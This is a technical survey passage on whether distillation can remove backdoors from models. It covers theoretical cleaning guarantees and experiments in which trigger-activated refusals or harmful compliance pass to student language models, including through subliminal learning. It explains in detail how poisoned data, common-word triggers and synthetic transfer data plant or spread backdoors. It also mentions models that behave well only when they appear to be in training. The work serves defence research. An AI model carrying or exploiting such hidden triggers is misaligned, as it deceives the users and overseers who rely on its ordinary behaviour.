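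1. Query the suspect to list the sets with large coefficients. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds them without going through every set. It includes every coefficient of size at least $2\tau/3$ and none smaller than $\tau/2$.
2. Set the suspect aside and estimate each listed coefficient from examples with trusted labels.

Suppose there are 20 bits and the right answer is whatever the majority of the first three bits are. As a sum, this is

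$$\operatorname{maj}(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

so four coefficients have size 0.5, the rest are zero, and $\tau=0.5$. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. An attacker plants a backdoor by reversing the answer on one of them.

Each coefficient is an average over all the inputs, so reversing one answer changes it by $2/2^{20}$, or about 0.000002. In the suspect, the four large coefficients therefore have sizes of about 0.499998 or 0.500002, and all the others have sizes of about 0.000002. The algorithm lists every coefficient whose size is above 0.333 and none whose size is below 0.25, so it finds the same four sets as it would in an honest model.

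The defender then estimates the four coefficients from, say, 1,000 examples with trusted labels. Each estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true value. The cleaned model adds the four terms and outputs the sign of the total. The true total is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the sign is right unless the four errors add up to 1 or more, which is extremely unlikely. The cleaned model then gives the majority on all 1,048,576 inputs, including the one the attacker altered, although the defender never learns which input that was.

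The general theorem allows a suspect to be wrong on up to $(\tau/12)^2$ of the inputs, about 1,800 in this example, and the attacker may choose which ones.

The suspect contributes only the list of sets, which is the same for every accurate suspect. In regeneration, the suspect also supplies the answers the student learns from. That would do no harm in this example, because taking the sign hides tiny differences. But for a model that outputs a number instead of a yes or no, the attacker could keep some influence over the result.

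With only 20 bits, a defender could easily learn the rule without the suspect, but the suspect becomes useful in larger problems. If the answer depends on ten bits out of a thousand, there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules from random examples as the number of bits grows, whereas the two-step procedure can clean a suspect in polynomial time. The theorem applies only if the suspect is extremely accurate. With ten relevant bits, the suspect can be wrong on only about one input in 38 million.

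#### Linear functions

When the answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues clean one answer at a time. To find the answer for $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$ and queries the suspect model at both. If the model outputs 3 at a distance of 1 from $x^*$ and 5 at a distance of 2 in the same direction, the line through these outputs gives 1 at $x^*$. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

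The defender draws the points so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the input space. An accurate suspect therefore gives correct outputs on most of them, wherever the attacker has planted errors. Averaging over noisy copies of an input lacks this advantage, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$.

The method needs no trusted labels, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$, but extending the line back to $x^*$ magnifies errors. With 100 numbers per input, getting an answer to within 1 requires a suspect that is right to within 0.0005 on at least 99% of inputs. The attacker can still choose the answer within that margin of 1. A version that uses trusted labels removes any consistent bias and slows the growth of errors. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster, by a factor of roughly $(nk^2)^k$ for a polynomial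 of degree $k$.

#### Why some assumption about the task is necessary

These results all assume that the true labels follow a simple kind of rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary if cleaning a model is to take less work than learning from scratch. If the true label of each input were decided by a separate coin toss, the suspect model's answers on some inputs would be no guide to the labels of others. A defender could do no better than compile a list of answers, which would be about as quick with trusted examples alone.

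A more general argument uses a theorem by Vitaly Feldman about learning algorithms that must work for every distribution of inputs. Such algorithms do not learn substantially faster by querying the true function than by seeing random examples of it. An honest suspect can be the true function, so a cleaning procedure that worked for every distribution would gain little from querying it. This argument applies only to defenders who can query the suspect but not read its weights, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether reading them would help.

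### How the two frameworks differ

The two sets of results make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the distribution of inputs and the true function | The attacker | Nature |
| Labels available to the defender | Only the suspect's | The suspect's, plus trusted labels for the Fourier method and the improved linear method |
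| Access to the suspect | Its full description | Its answers only |
| True labels | Follow a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| What the defender produces | A verdict on one input | A clean model, or a clean answer for one input |
| Success | Noticing that the suspect's answer differs from the honest function's | An accurate result that does not depend on the attacker's choices |

For a backdoor like "tq", it is more realistic to let the attacker pick the trigger. It is also reasonable to assume that an attacker who publishes a model cannot control the true answers to users' questions. Under these assumptions, however, the defender must know that the task has a suitable structure and, for the strongest result, have some trusted labels. The game analyzed by Christiano and colleagues requires no trusted labels, so it is closer to regeneration, but its guarantee depends on a random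 trigger, which real attackers have no reason to use.

### What follows for language models

Neither framework gives a guarantee for a large language model. Nobody has shown that the right answers to users' requests follow a rule with few large Fourier coefficients, or any other rule that these cleaning methods can handle. Most of the methods also require uniformly distributed inputs, and prompts are far from uniformly distributed.

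The VC dimension does not help either. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that bounds based on it are loose for networks as large as current language models. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the relearning defence would be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in 30 billion, and few attackers would need to keep the changes that rare.

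The theorems about 0-or-1 functions also require the honest and backdoored models to agree exactly on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so they do not cover a backdoor that slightly shifts a language model's ordinary outputs. A defender can still compare a student's answer with the teacher's on a suspicious request, but has no bound on how often the comparison will give the wrong result.

The impossibility results do not carry over directly either, because they show that some functions defeat every efficient defence, not that the backdoors people actually plant do. Choudhary and colleagues mention work by Kalavasis and others that uses obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in any neural network, including language models, but this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

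Kaneko also proves that cryptography cannot protect a common type of backdoor attack. Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen response. The model must then learn from these examples the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

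Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the backdoor became effective at about the same rate as the defender became able to reconstruct its rule. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result does not apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training, as in the white-box backdoors. It also covers only the recovery of the trigger rule, and assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone who downloads a model with no idea what the trigger might be would not have such examples.

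Christiano and colleagues doubt defences that rely on relearning for a different reason. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns, without any attacker, to behave well only when it appears to be in training. If ordinary training produced that behaviour once, similar relearning might well produce it again. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, such as the depth check for decision trees, but have none for neural networks.

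## What the student is shown: triggered prompts, text and probabilities

No proof covers language models, so only experiments can show how often a backdoor passes to a student. Their results depend heavily on how much of the hidden behaviour the transfer data contains. If some prompts contain the trigger, the teacher shows the behaviour in its answers. If none do, a student can still learn it from slight changes in the teacher's ordinary answers, mainly through the probabilities.

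### A slight change, in text and in probabilities

Suppose an attacker builds a trigger from several common words, including "name". When an ordinary request contains "name", a model without the backdoor starts its answer with a refusal 0.1% of the time, and the backdoored teacher does so 2% of the time. A defender has 3,000 prompts, and 150 of them contain the word.

In text distillation, the teacher refuses about one in 50 of the 150 prompts that contain the word "name", which gives three refusals. It also refuses about three of the other 2,850 prompts, at its ordinary rate of 0.1%. The student would have to learn the effect of "name" from six refusals, only three of which involve the word. In probability distillation, the student is shown a refusal probability of 2% for all 150 prompts and 0.1% for the other 2,850, so the effect of the word is clear.

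As in the earlier example about the capital of France, text and probabilities give the student the same push on average. If the student starts with a 0.1% chance of refusing a prompt with "name", the average push towards refusing is 0.019. Probabilities give exactly this push every time, but the push from a single text answer has a standard deviation of 0.14, about seven times the average.

A defender can also remove the signal from text. Six refusals are easy to find and delete, and a refusal with a 2% probability never appears if the teacher always writes its most probable token. When the student is trained on probabilities instead, there is no suspicious answer for the defender to delete.

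### The same prompts in both forms

Mansurov and colleagues tested this contrast directly. Their teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, each fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, half of which paired a triggered request with a fixed refusal. They made four versions of each teacher. Three had rare triggers (the word "BadMagic" and the numbers 86465 and 19152). The fourth was triggered by the words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the request, a trigger modelled on De Muri and colleagues' design.

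They distilled every teacher into a student of its own size and a smaller one, using two forms of distillation. The 3,000 prompts were either questions from Dolly, a public collection of human-written instructions, or requests to continue a list of numbers. These combinations produced 64 students.

The text students refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the base models' 2.2% before distillation. The probability students refused 20.5% on average. The table shows how often the probability students trained on Dolly refused requests with each trigger. Without a trigger, the same students refused between 2.5% and 6% of requests.

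| Student | "BadMagic" | 86465 | 19152 | Three common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 17.0% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 56.5% |

The common-word trigger worked best for every student, as expected from the example above. When the prompts were lists of numbers, which presumably contain few such words, the trigger averaged only 5% in the students trained on probabilities.

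Mansurov and colleagues trained most students only once, so individual figures could change considerably in a second run. The difference between training on text and training on probabilities is much more reliable, because on Dolly the probability student refused more triggered requests than the matching text student in all 16 comparisons.

Text distillation may still have left a trace of the backdoor. After a triggered request, the typical probability per token that Gemma-4B assigned to the planted refusal sentence was about 4% before distillation, 25% after text distillation on Dolly and 56% after probability distillation. There was no student of a clean teacher for comparison, so some of this rise could be a general change of style. But 3,000 examples is a small transfer set, and a student trained on much more text from the same teacher might start to refuse.

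Another doubt is that the students may have learned to refuse anything that looks garbled. One student, asked for the best countries to visit with "19152" inserted in the request, refused, saying the year might contain a typo. Another said it could not write a database query containing "BadMagic" because that was not valid syntax. The common words often made a request ungrammatical, and students frequently replied that they did not understand it. The base models had answered these requests, so distillation did change the students, but Mansurov and colleagues did not test them with other strings.

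### Benchmark knowledge passes through text

Distillation through text can still pass on some of what a teacher has learned. Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers on questions from two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and distilled them on prompts that contained no test material. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-0.6B after text distillation on Dolly.

| Test | Before distillation | Student of a clean teacher | Student of a teacher trained on the test |
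|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Over all four students, the average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with text, and by the same amount with probabilities. Even text containing only numbers raised it by about three points. GPQA had only 198 questions, so a five-point gain in a single student is about ten questions and could easily be luck. The eight-point gap between the two students on ARC-Challenge, a much larger test, is better evidence.

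Mansurov and colleagues argue that training on a benchmark changes a teacher's answers to many kinds of prompt, whereas a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present. Text sampled from the teacher then contains many small signs of the benchmark training and very few of the backdoor. The student may not have gained knowledge of science, though. The teachers had learned to answer with a single letter, and some of the student's gain could be skill at that format.

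### Invented images that reach the trigger

A defender who has no suitable data may generate synthetic transfer data, which can accidentally contain the trigger. Hong, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023). They planted ten different backdoors in teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and distilled each teacher using several kinds of image. With 10,000 clean real images, no backdoor succeeded more than 17.8% of the time in the student. With synthetic or unrelated images, three to eight of the ten backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time, depending on the method.

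Two of the methods generate images by searching for inputs $x$ on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most:

$$\max_x\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Searching for images on which the student and teacher disagree is a sensible way to find what the student has yet to learn. But the search tends to move towards the trigger, because a student without the backdoor disagrees strongly with the teacher on triggered images. The student then trains on the images found, together with the teacher's answers. One trigger, a patch of three by three pixels, succeeded 1.7% of the time in a student trained on real images and 96.8% of the time in a student trained on images from such a search.

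The remaining method cuts many small patches from one large photograph, without searching for anything. It still passed on a watermark-like trigger with a 100% success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of the altered patches happened to resemble this trigger, which looks rather like random noise.

With the grid-shaped trigger, the backdoor succeeded 4.3% of the time in the student trained on real images and 96.9% of the time in the one trained on invented images, even though the first student was more accurate (74.6% against 71.9%). This counts against the explanation that students trained on real images simply learned less of everything, which might otherwise seem plausible because they were often less accurate than those trained on invented images.

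Searching does not always find the trigger. Patterns spread faintly over the whole image mostly failed to transfer, with success rates as low as zero. The grid trigger's success rate also fell to 4.6% when the teacher was a deeper network. Hong and colleagues tested only images, but a defender who searched for prompts on which two language models disagree could also miss the trigger.

### When an attacker supplies some of the prompts

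An attacker who can contribute to a public dataset may be able to plant triggered prompts in it. Sumit and colleagues studied this case with the "tq" backdoor. Of their 3,000 transfer prompts, 150 (5%) contained the trigger, either at a random point in the request or at the end. They distilled larger Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models into smaller ones from the same families, using three teachers for each family and trigger position.

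They wanted to know whether a student inherits the teacher's backdoor or learns a different one of its own. For this they defined selectivity, which compares the trigger with six control strings of the same length ("zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq"):

$$S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j$$

Here $A$ is the share of requests with "tq" that the model refuses, and $C_j$ is the share it refuses with the $j$-th control string. The Qwen teachers with an appended trigger, which refused requests containing almost any stray pair of letters, have a selectivity of only half a percentage point.

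The transfer data contained the trigger, so a student could learn the backdoor from the 150 triggered prompts without inheriting anything else from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues therefore trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. They paired the triggered prompts with the planted refusal and the rest with answers written by people. The table gives averages, with selectivity in percentage points.

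| Family and trigger position | Teacher's selectivity | Student refuses with "tq" | Student refuses with control strings | Student's selectivity | Selectivity with no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 45.0 | 16.1% | 18.6% | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, appended | 0.5 | 95.0% | 43.7% | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 61.2 | 47.4% | 28.4% | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, appended | 29.4 | 96.9% | 5.8% | 91.0 | 88.6 |
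| Gemma, random | 85.8 | 79.2% | 25.5% | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, appended | 86.6 | 97.4% | 16.9% | 80.5 | 77.1 |

With an appended trigger, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost equally well with or without a teacher, so their high rates are poor evidence that they inherited it. The teacher made a large difference for Qwen with an appended trigger and for Gemma with a randomly placed one. Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger is easy to learn from 150 examples because it always occurs in the same place, whereas a randomly placed one occurs in 150 different contexts, but their experiments do not establish this.

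The students' backdoors could also depend more on the trigger's position than the teachers' did. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of requests still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests when "tq" was inside the request. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests, but 85% to 88% when "tq" was at the end, as it had been in the transfer data.

The last group of students learned from the teacher's text but not its probabilities. In the Qwen experiment with an appended trigger, they refused 62% of triggered requests, compared with 95% for students given both text and probabilities and about 10% for students with no teacher. Text alone can therefore pass on a backdoor quite well when the data includes triggered prompts.

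This is slightly puzzling, because the text students and the students with no teacher saw the same planted refusal on the same 150 prompts, and only the answers they saw for the other 2,850 differed. Sumit and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small student finds a related model's writing easier to imitate than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. Rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style would test this.

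Qwen students refused 7% of requests with an appended "tq" when the transfer set included 60 triggered prompts, 95% when it included 150, and 98% when it included 300. The transfer set always had 3,000 prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters.

### When the student writes and the teacher grades

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point in that answer closer to the teacher's. The student never trains on the teacher's text, which might seem to protect it from a teacher's harmful answers.

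*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The teacher complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger, which appeared in 2% of the transfer prompts. The teacher and student were both versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

| What the student learned from | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
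| Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | 89.2% | 15.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is smaller than the reported spread in each figure. So training on text instead of probabilities did little to protect this student when the data included triggered prompts, although it gave more protection to the students that Mansurov and colleagues trained on ordinary prompts.

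The teacher rewarding the student's occasional harmful answers can't fully explain the high rate in the last row, because the backdoor still passed when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful answer before the teacher graded it. To test whether the signal was in the teacher's probabilities, they paired each triggered prompt with a prompt that had the same meaning but no trigger, averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two, and used that average to train the student on both. The trigger then had almost no effect on the student, so the information must have been in the difference between the teacher's probabilities for the two prompts.

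One defence replaces unusual words in a prompt with synonyms. If this changes the teacher's probabilities by more than a set amount, the student trains on the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This cut the rate of harmful answers when the trigger was present from 89% to 15%. The defence looks for uncommon words, so it would probably miss a trigger made of common ones.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, show that a few triggered prompts can be enough to transfer a backdoor. They added ten triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones and distilled a backdoored Qwen2.5-3B into a clean copy of the same model. The student almost never gave harmful answers to triggered requests after eight passes through the data, but it did so about 67% of the time after 16. Without the trigger, it remained safer than it had been before distillation,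 so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

The amount of detail in the teacher's grading also affected how quickly the student acquired the backdoor. The teacher supplied its probability either for only the token the student had written or for the four or 16 tokens the student considered most likely. After 12 passes, the backdoor rate was still near zero with a single token but had exceeded 40% with four or 16. Luo and colleagues found the same order in most of their comparisons. Supplying less detail usually delayed the backdoor but did not reliably prevent it.

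### Rare triggers that never occur in the prompts

Experiments disagree about whether backdoors with rare triggers transfer to the student when the defender keeps the trigger out of the prompts. Sumit and colleagues trained students from every family on transfer data with no triggered prompts. These students refused at most 2.4% of requests with "tq", and their selectivity was within half a percentage point of zero. De Muri and colleagues also found almost no transfer from rare triggers, but Mansurov and colleagues found a good deal of transfer when students learned from probabilities.

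The counting method could explain the conflict with Sumit and colleagues, whose word-for-word count would have missed the reworded refusals from Mansurov and colleagues' student models. It cannot explain the conflict with De Muri and colleagues, who, like Mansurov and colleagues, used a language model as the judge. Both of these groups tested the trigger "BadMagic" with probability distillation, so their experiments are easy to compare.

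| | De Muri and colleagues | Mansurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher shows the hidden behaviour with "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 98.5% to 100% |
| Hidden behaviour | Complying with harmful requests | Refusing requests |
| Student | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Smaller Qwen3 and Gemma models |
| Transfer prompts | Alpaca, about 52,000 | Dolly, 3,000 |
| What the judge counted | Only the highest harmfulness score | Any explicit refusal |
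| Student shows it with "BadMagic" | 0.7% | 11.0% to 41.5% |
| Student shows it without | 3.0% | 3.0% to 4.0% |

The weak teacher may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the backdoor also failed to transfer from RLHF-p, De Muri and colleagues' one strong teacher with a rare trigger. Shared starting weights don't explain the difference either, because both experiments included students built on the same base model as their teachers.

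The hidden behaviour seems a more likely cause. A teacher's slight tendency to refuse can affect its response to any harmless prompt, while a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests has little opportunity to affect those responses. Still, De Muri and colleagues' common-word trigger did transfer some harmful compliance through the same Alpaca prompts, so training on such prompts must convey some information about it.

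It is also possible that the students in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment learned little of the backdoor and became more likely to refuse any request containing something odd. Testing those students with control strings like the ones Sumit and colleagues used would check this without new training. If "GoodMagic" or 53127 produced as many refusals as the real triggers, the students would have learned to refuse requests containing stray strings in general.

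If the real triggers produced clearly more, the next step would be to build two equally strong teachers from one base model. The trigger "BadMagic" would make one refuse and the other comply with harmful requests. An experimenter would distil both, along with a clean teacher, on the same trigger-free prompts, with several training runs each. If only refusal passed to the students, the hidden behaviour would explain the disagreement. If both behaviours passed, the most likely cause would be the weaker teacher or the older Llama 2 student. If neither passed, it would be the choice of models or prompts.

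## Whether it matters that student and teacher share starting weights

Even if a defender keeps the trigger and the hidden behaviour out of the transfer data, the student may still acquire the backdoor. Students can pick up a teacher's traits from data that has no visible connection with those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. This effect depends heavily on whether the two models started from the same weights, which the defender can choose.

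### Owls and lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. In their main experiment, the teacher was a language model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling it that it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them. This student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference did not transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

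In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B. The student named the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. In a further test, the rate was 90.8% when the prompts were lists of random numbers, 63.1% for random gibberish and 34.3% for medical questions. A defender's prompts would look more like the medical questions, which still transferred a good deal of the preference.

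### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, where it is easier to analyse. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, trains only on images of pure noise, and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs.

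When Li and colleagues ran this experiment, the student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student that started from different random weights got 9.52% right, about the same as guessing. The extra outputs carry information about digits because they depend on the same inner layers as the digit outputs, and the teacher's training changed those layers. The student still reached 73.11% when only the inner layers could change, but it did no better than an untrained network when those layers were frozen.

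### Why a shared start pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the theorem in a linear form that takes only a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta_T$ the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Put the model's outputs on all the transfer inputs into one long list, $z(\theta)$, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, starting from $\theta_0$. If the teacher's change is small, then

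$$z(\theta_0+\Delta_T)-z(\theta_0)\approx J\Delta_T$$

The student also starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top\big(z(\theta_0+\Delta_T)-z(\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$$

To compare the directions of the two changes, take their inner product:

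$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\geq 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the transfer inputs are. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any output in the transfer data. Distilling on probabilities adds a weighting inside the square but does not change the sign, and randomly drawn text only adds noise.

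Now suppose that the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta_T=-\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The loss could reward recognising digits, loving owls or obeying a trigger. The student's step changes this loss by

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S\approx-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\leq 0$$

To first order, then, the student either improves at the teacher's task or stays the same, without ever training on it.

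The proof uses the shared start twice. It makes the difference between the two models' outputs equal to the effect of the teacher's training and nothing else, and it puts the same $J$ on both sides of the product. A student with other starting weights has its own matrix, $J'$, and its outputs already differ from the untrained teacher's by some amount $g$. Its first step then satisfies

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,(J'\Delta_T)\cdot(J\Delta_T+g)$$

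which can be positive or negative. If the two networks have different designs, their weights do not correspond at all and the product has no meaning.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its output is $a+0.1b$ on an ordinary prompt and $b$ on a triggered one. An attacker plants a backdoor by setting $b$ to 1, which moves the triggered output from 0 to 1 and the ordinary output from 0 to 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights and trains only on the ordinary prompt has to raise its output to 0.1. Gradient descent does this mostly through $a$, which affects the ordinary output ten times as much as $b$ does, and ends with $a\approx 0.099$ and $b\approx 0.0099$. The student then matches the teacher on the ordinary prompt, and its triggered output is about 1% of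 the teacher's.

If the transfer data also includes a second ordinary prompt, with output $a+0.2b$, only $a=0$ and $b=1$ match the teacher on both prompts, so with enough training the student acquires the whole backdoor. More varied transfer data can therefore pass on more of what the teacher learned.

In a real network, the numbers 0.1 and 0.2 would depend on the starting weights, so a student with different starting weights could have the output $a-0.1b$ on the first prompt. Training on that prompt would then make $b$ slightly negative, moving the student away from the backdoor.

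Inferring a change in weights from outputs is harder when the outputs are noisy. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) models subliminal learning in language models as this kind of inference from noisy outputs, to explain why demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

The theorem also covers only the first small step. Zhang and Chen found that students of digit classifiers learned more as the teacher moved away from the shared starting weights, up to a point, and then learned less. They attribute the decline to the linear approximation failing over large distances.

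Zhang and Chen study quantum networks, but they also tested ordinary image classifiers in a way that resembles regeneration more closely than the noise experiment does. They trained a clean network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the clean network and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs, on images of digits. In a very small network, with four hidden units, the student swapped trousers and sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider networks passed on less, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost nothing. All these students shared their teacher's starting weights, so a shared start is not enough for a hidden behaviour to transfer.

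### A backdoor that passes through numbers

A student inherits a backdoor only if it learns both the behaviour and its trigger, whereas a preference for owls shows up whenever someone asks about animals. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student can learn both from number sequences.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt gave a female name, and in English otherwise. The training data had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 without names. They made three teachers this way. On average, the teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training data, 95.1% of prompts with new female names, and none of the prompts with male names or no name.

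Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers removed answers identical to those of the original model. They scored each remaining answer by how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the original model, and kept the top half, about 90,000 answers. The students started from the original Qwen3.5-9B and learned to match the teacher's probabilities, restricted to the 29 tokens that can occur in a list of numbers. Neither the prompts nor the answers contained a name or a French word.

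After 16 passes through the data, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names from the teachers' training. The rate was 20.2% for new female names and 17.3% when the prompt introduced the name in a new way. With a male name or no name, it was 0.0%. The students had therefore learned the rule rather than a general tendency to answer in French. The three students varied widely, with rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% for the names from the teachers' training.

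The backdoor also passed through text alone, but that took far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million sampled number sequences, 50 times as many as the others, first answered in French after about 3.4 million of them. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The comparison with the other students is rough, because this was a single student and its teacher had acquired the backdoor by a different method. Still, the result suggests that Mansurov and colleagues may have found no effect for text partly because they used only 3,000 prompts.

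A defender would probably see less transfer than this, because nobody cleaning a model would deliberately keep the answers most characteristic of the suspect model. A defender who has the original model could also discard those answers, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

The other reason is how the students trained. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and learns a compact correction to them. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 is the product of a 4,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,000 one, so training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Dubiński and colleagues applied these corrections only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. When they also applied rank-8 corrections to the other layers, in both teacher and student, the students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time.

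De Muri and colleagues' test of six published backdoors supports this caution. Almost nothing transferred to their students, which shared the teacher's base model, but training could change all of their weights. The hidden behaviours also differed, so the comparison does not show whether the training method was the reason.

### What carries the trait

The competing explanations have different implications for a defender. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that certain numbers and animals are "entangled", so raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of a particular number, such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that traits still transfer when the data contains no entangled tokens. They attribute the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different biases would have chosen different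 tokens. Masking these during training removed the effect. But a defender who does not know the hidden behaviour has no second teacher to compare with. Masking every token on which the suspect differs from a clean model would also remove much of what the student is supposed to learn.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how such tokens could transmit a trait. A steering vector is a fixed list of values added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. The researchers found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The vectors also predicted which traits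 would transfer. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that could not change the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

This account fits simple preferences better than learned skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained one teacher to count letters and another to imitate a small random neural network, and both skills partly passed to students through unrelated text. A steering vector optimised directly for each task did about as well as some students on familiar inputs, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. A single vector may still be enough for a backdoor. The teacher in the 4.5-million-sequence experiment was an ordinary Qwen model with one steering vector added, which made it answer in French only after female names.

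Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also doubt that a steering vector fully explains the transfer. Their students resembled a steering vector only when the teacher had been given its bias with one. Students of teachers with system prompts acquired the preference without that resemblance. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, unrelated to meaning. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and started both teacher and student from the noisy model. The preference shifted 1.9 times as much in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful connections carried the trait. On this view, teacher and student need the same starting weights because two separately trained models would not have the same accidental connections.

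In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank that varied by animal, and it vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on context. A student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the same prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Its rate before training was 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences in three language models when all the weights were trained.

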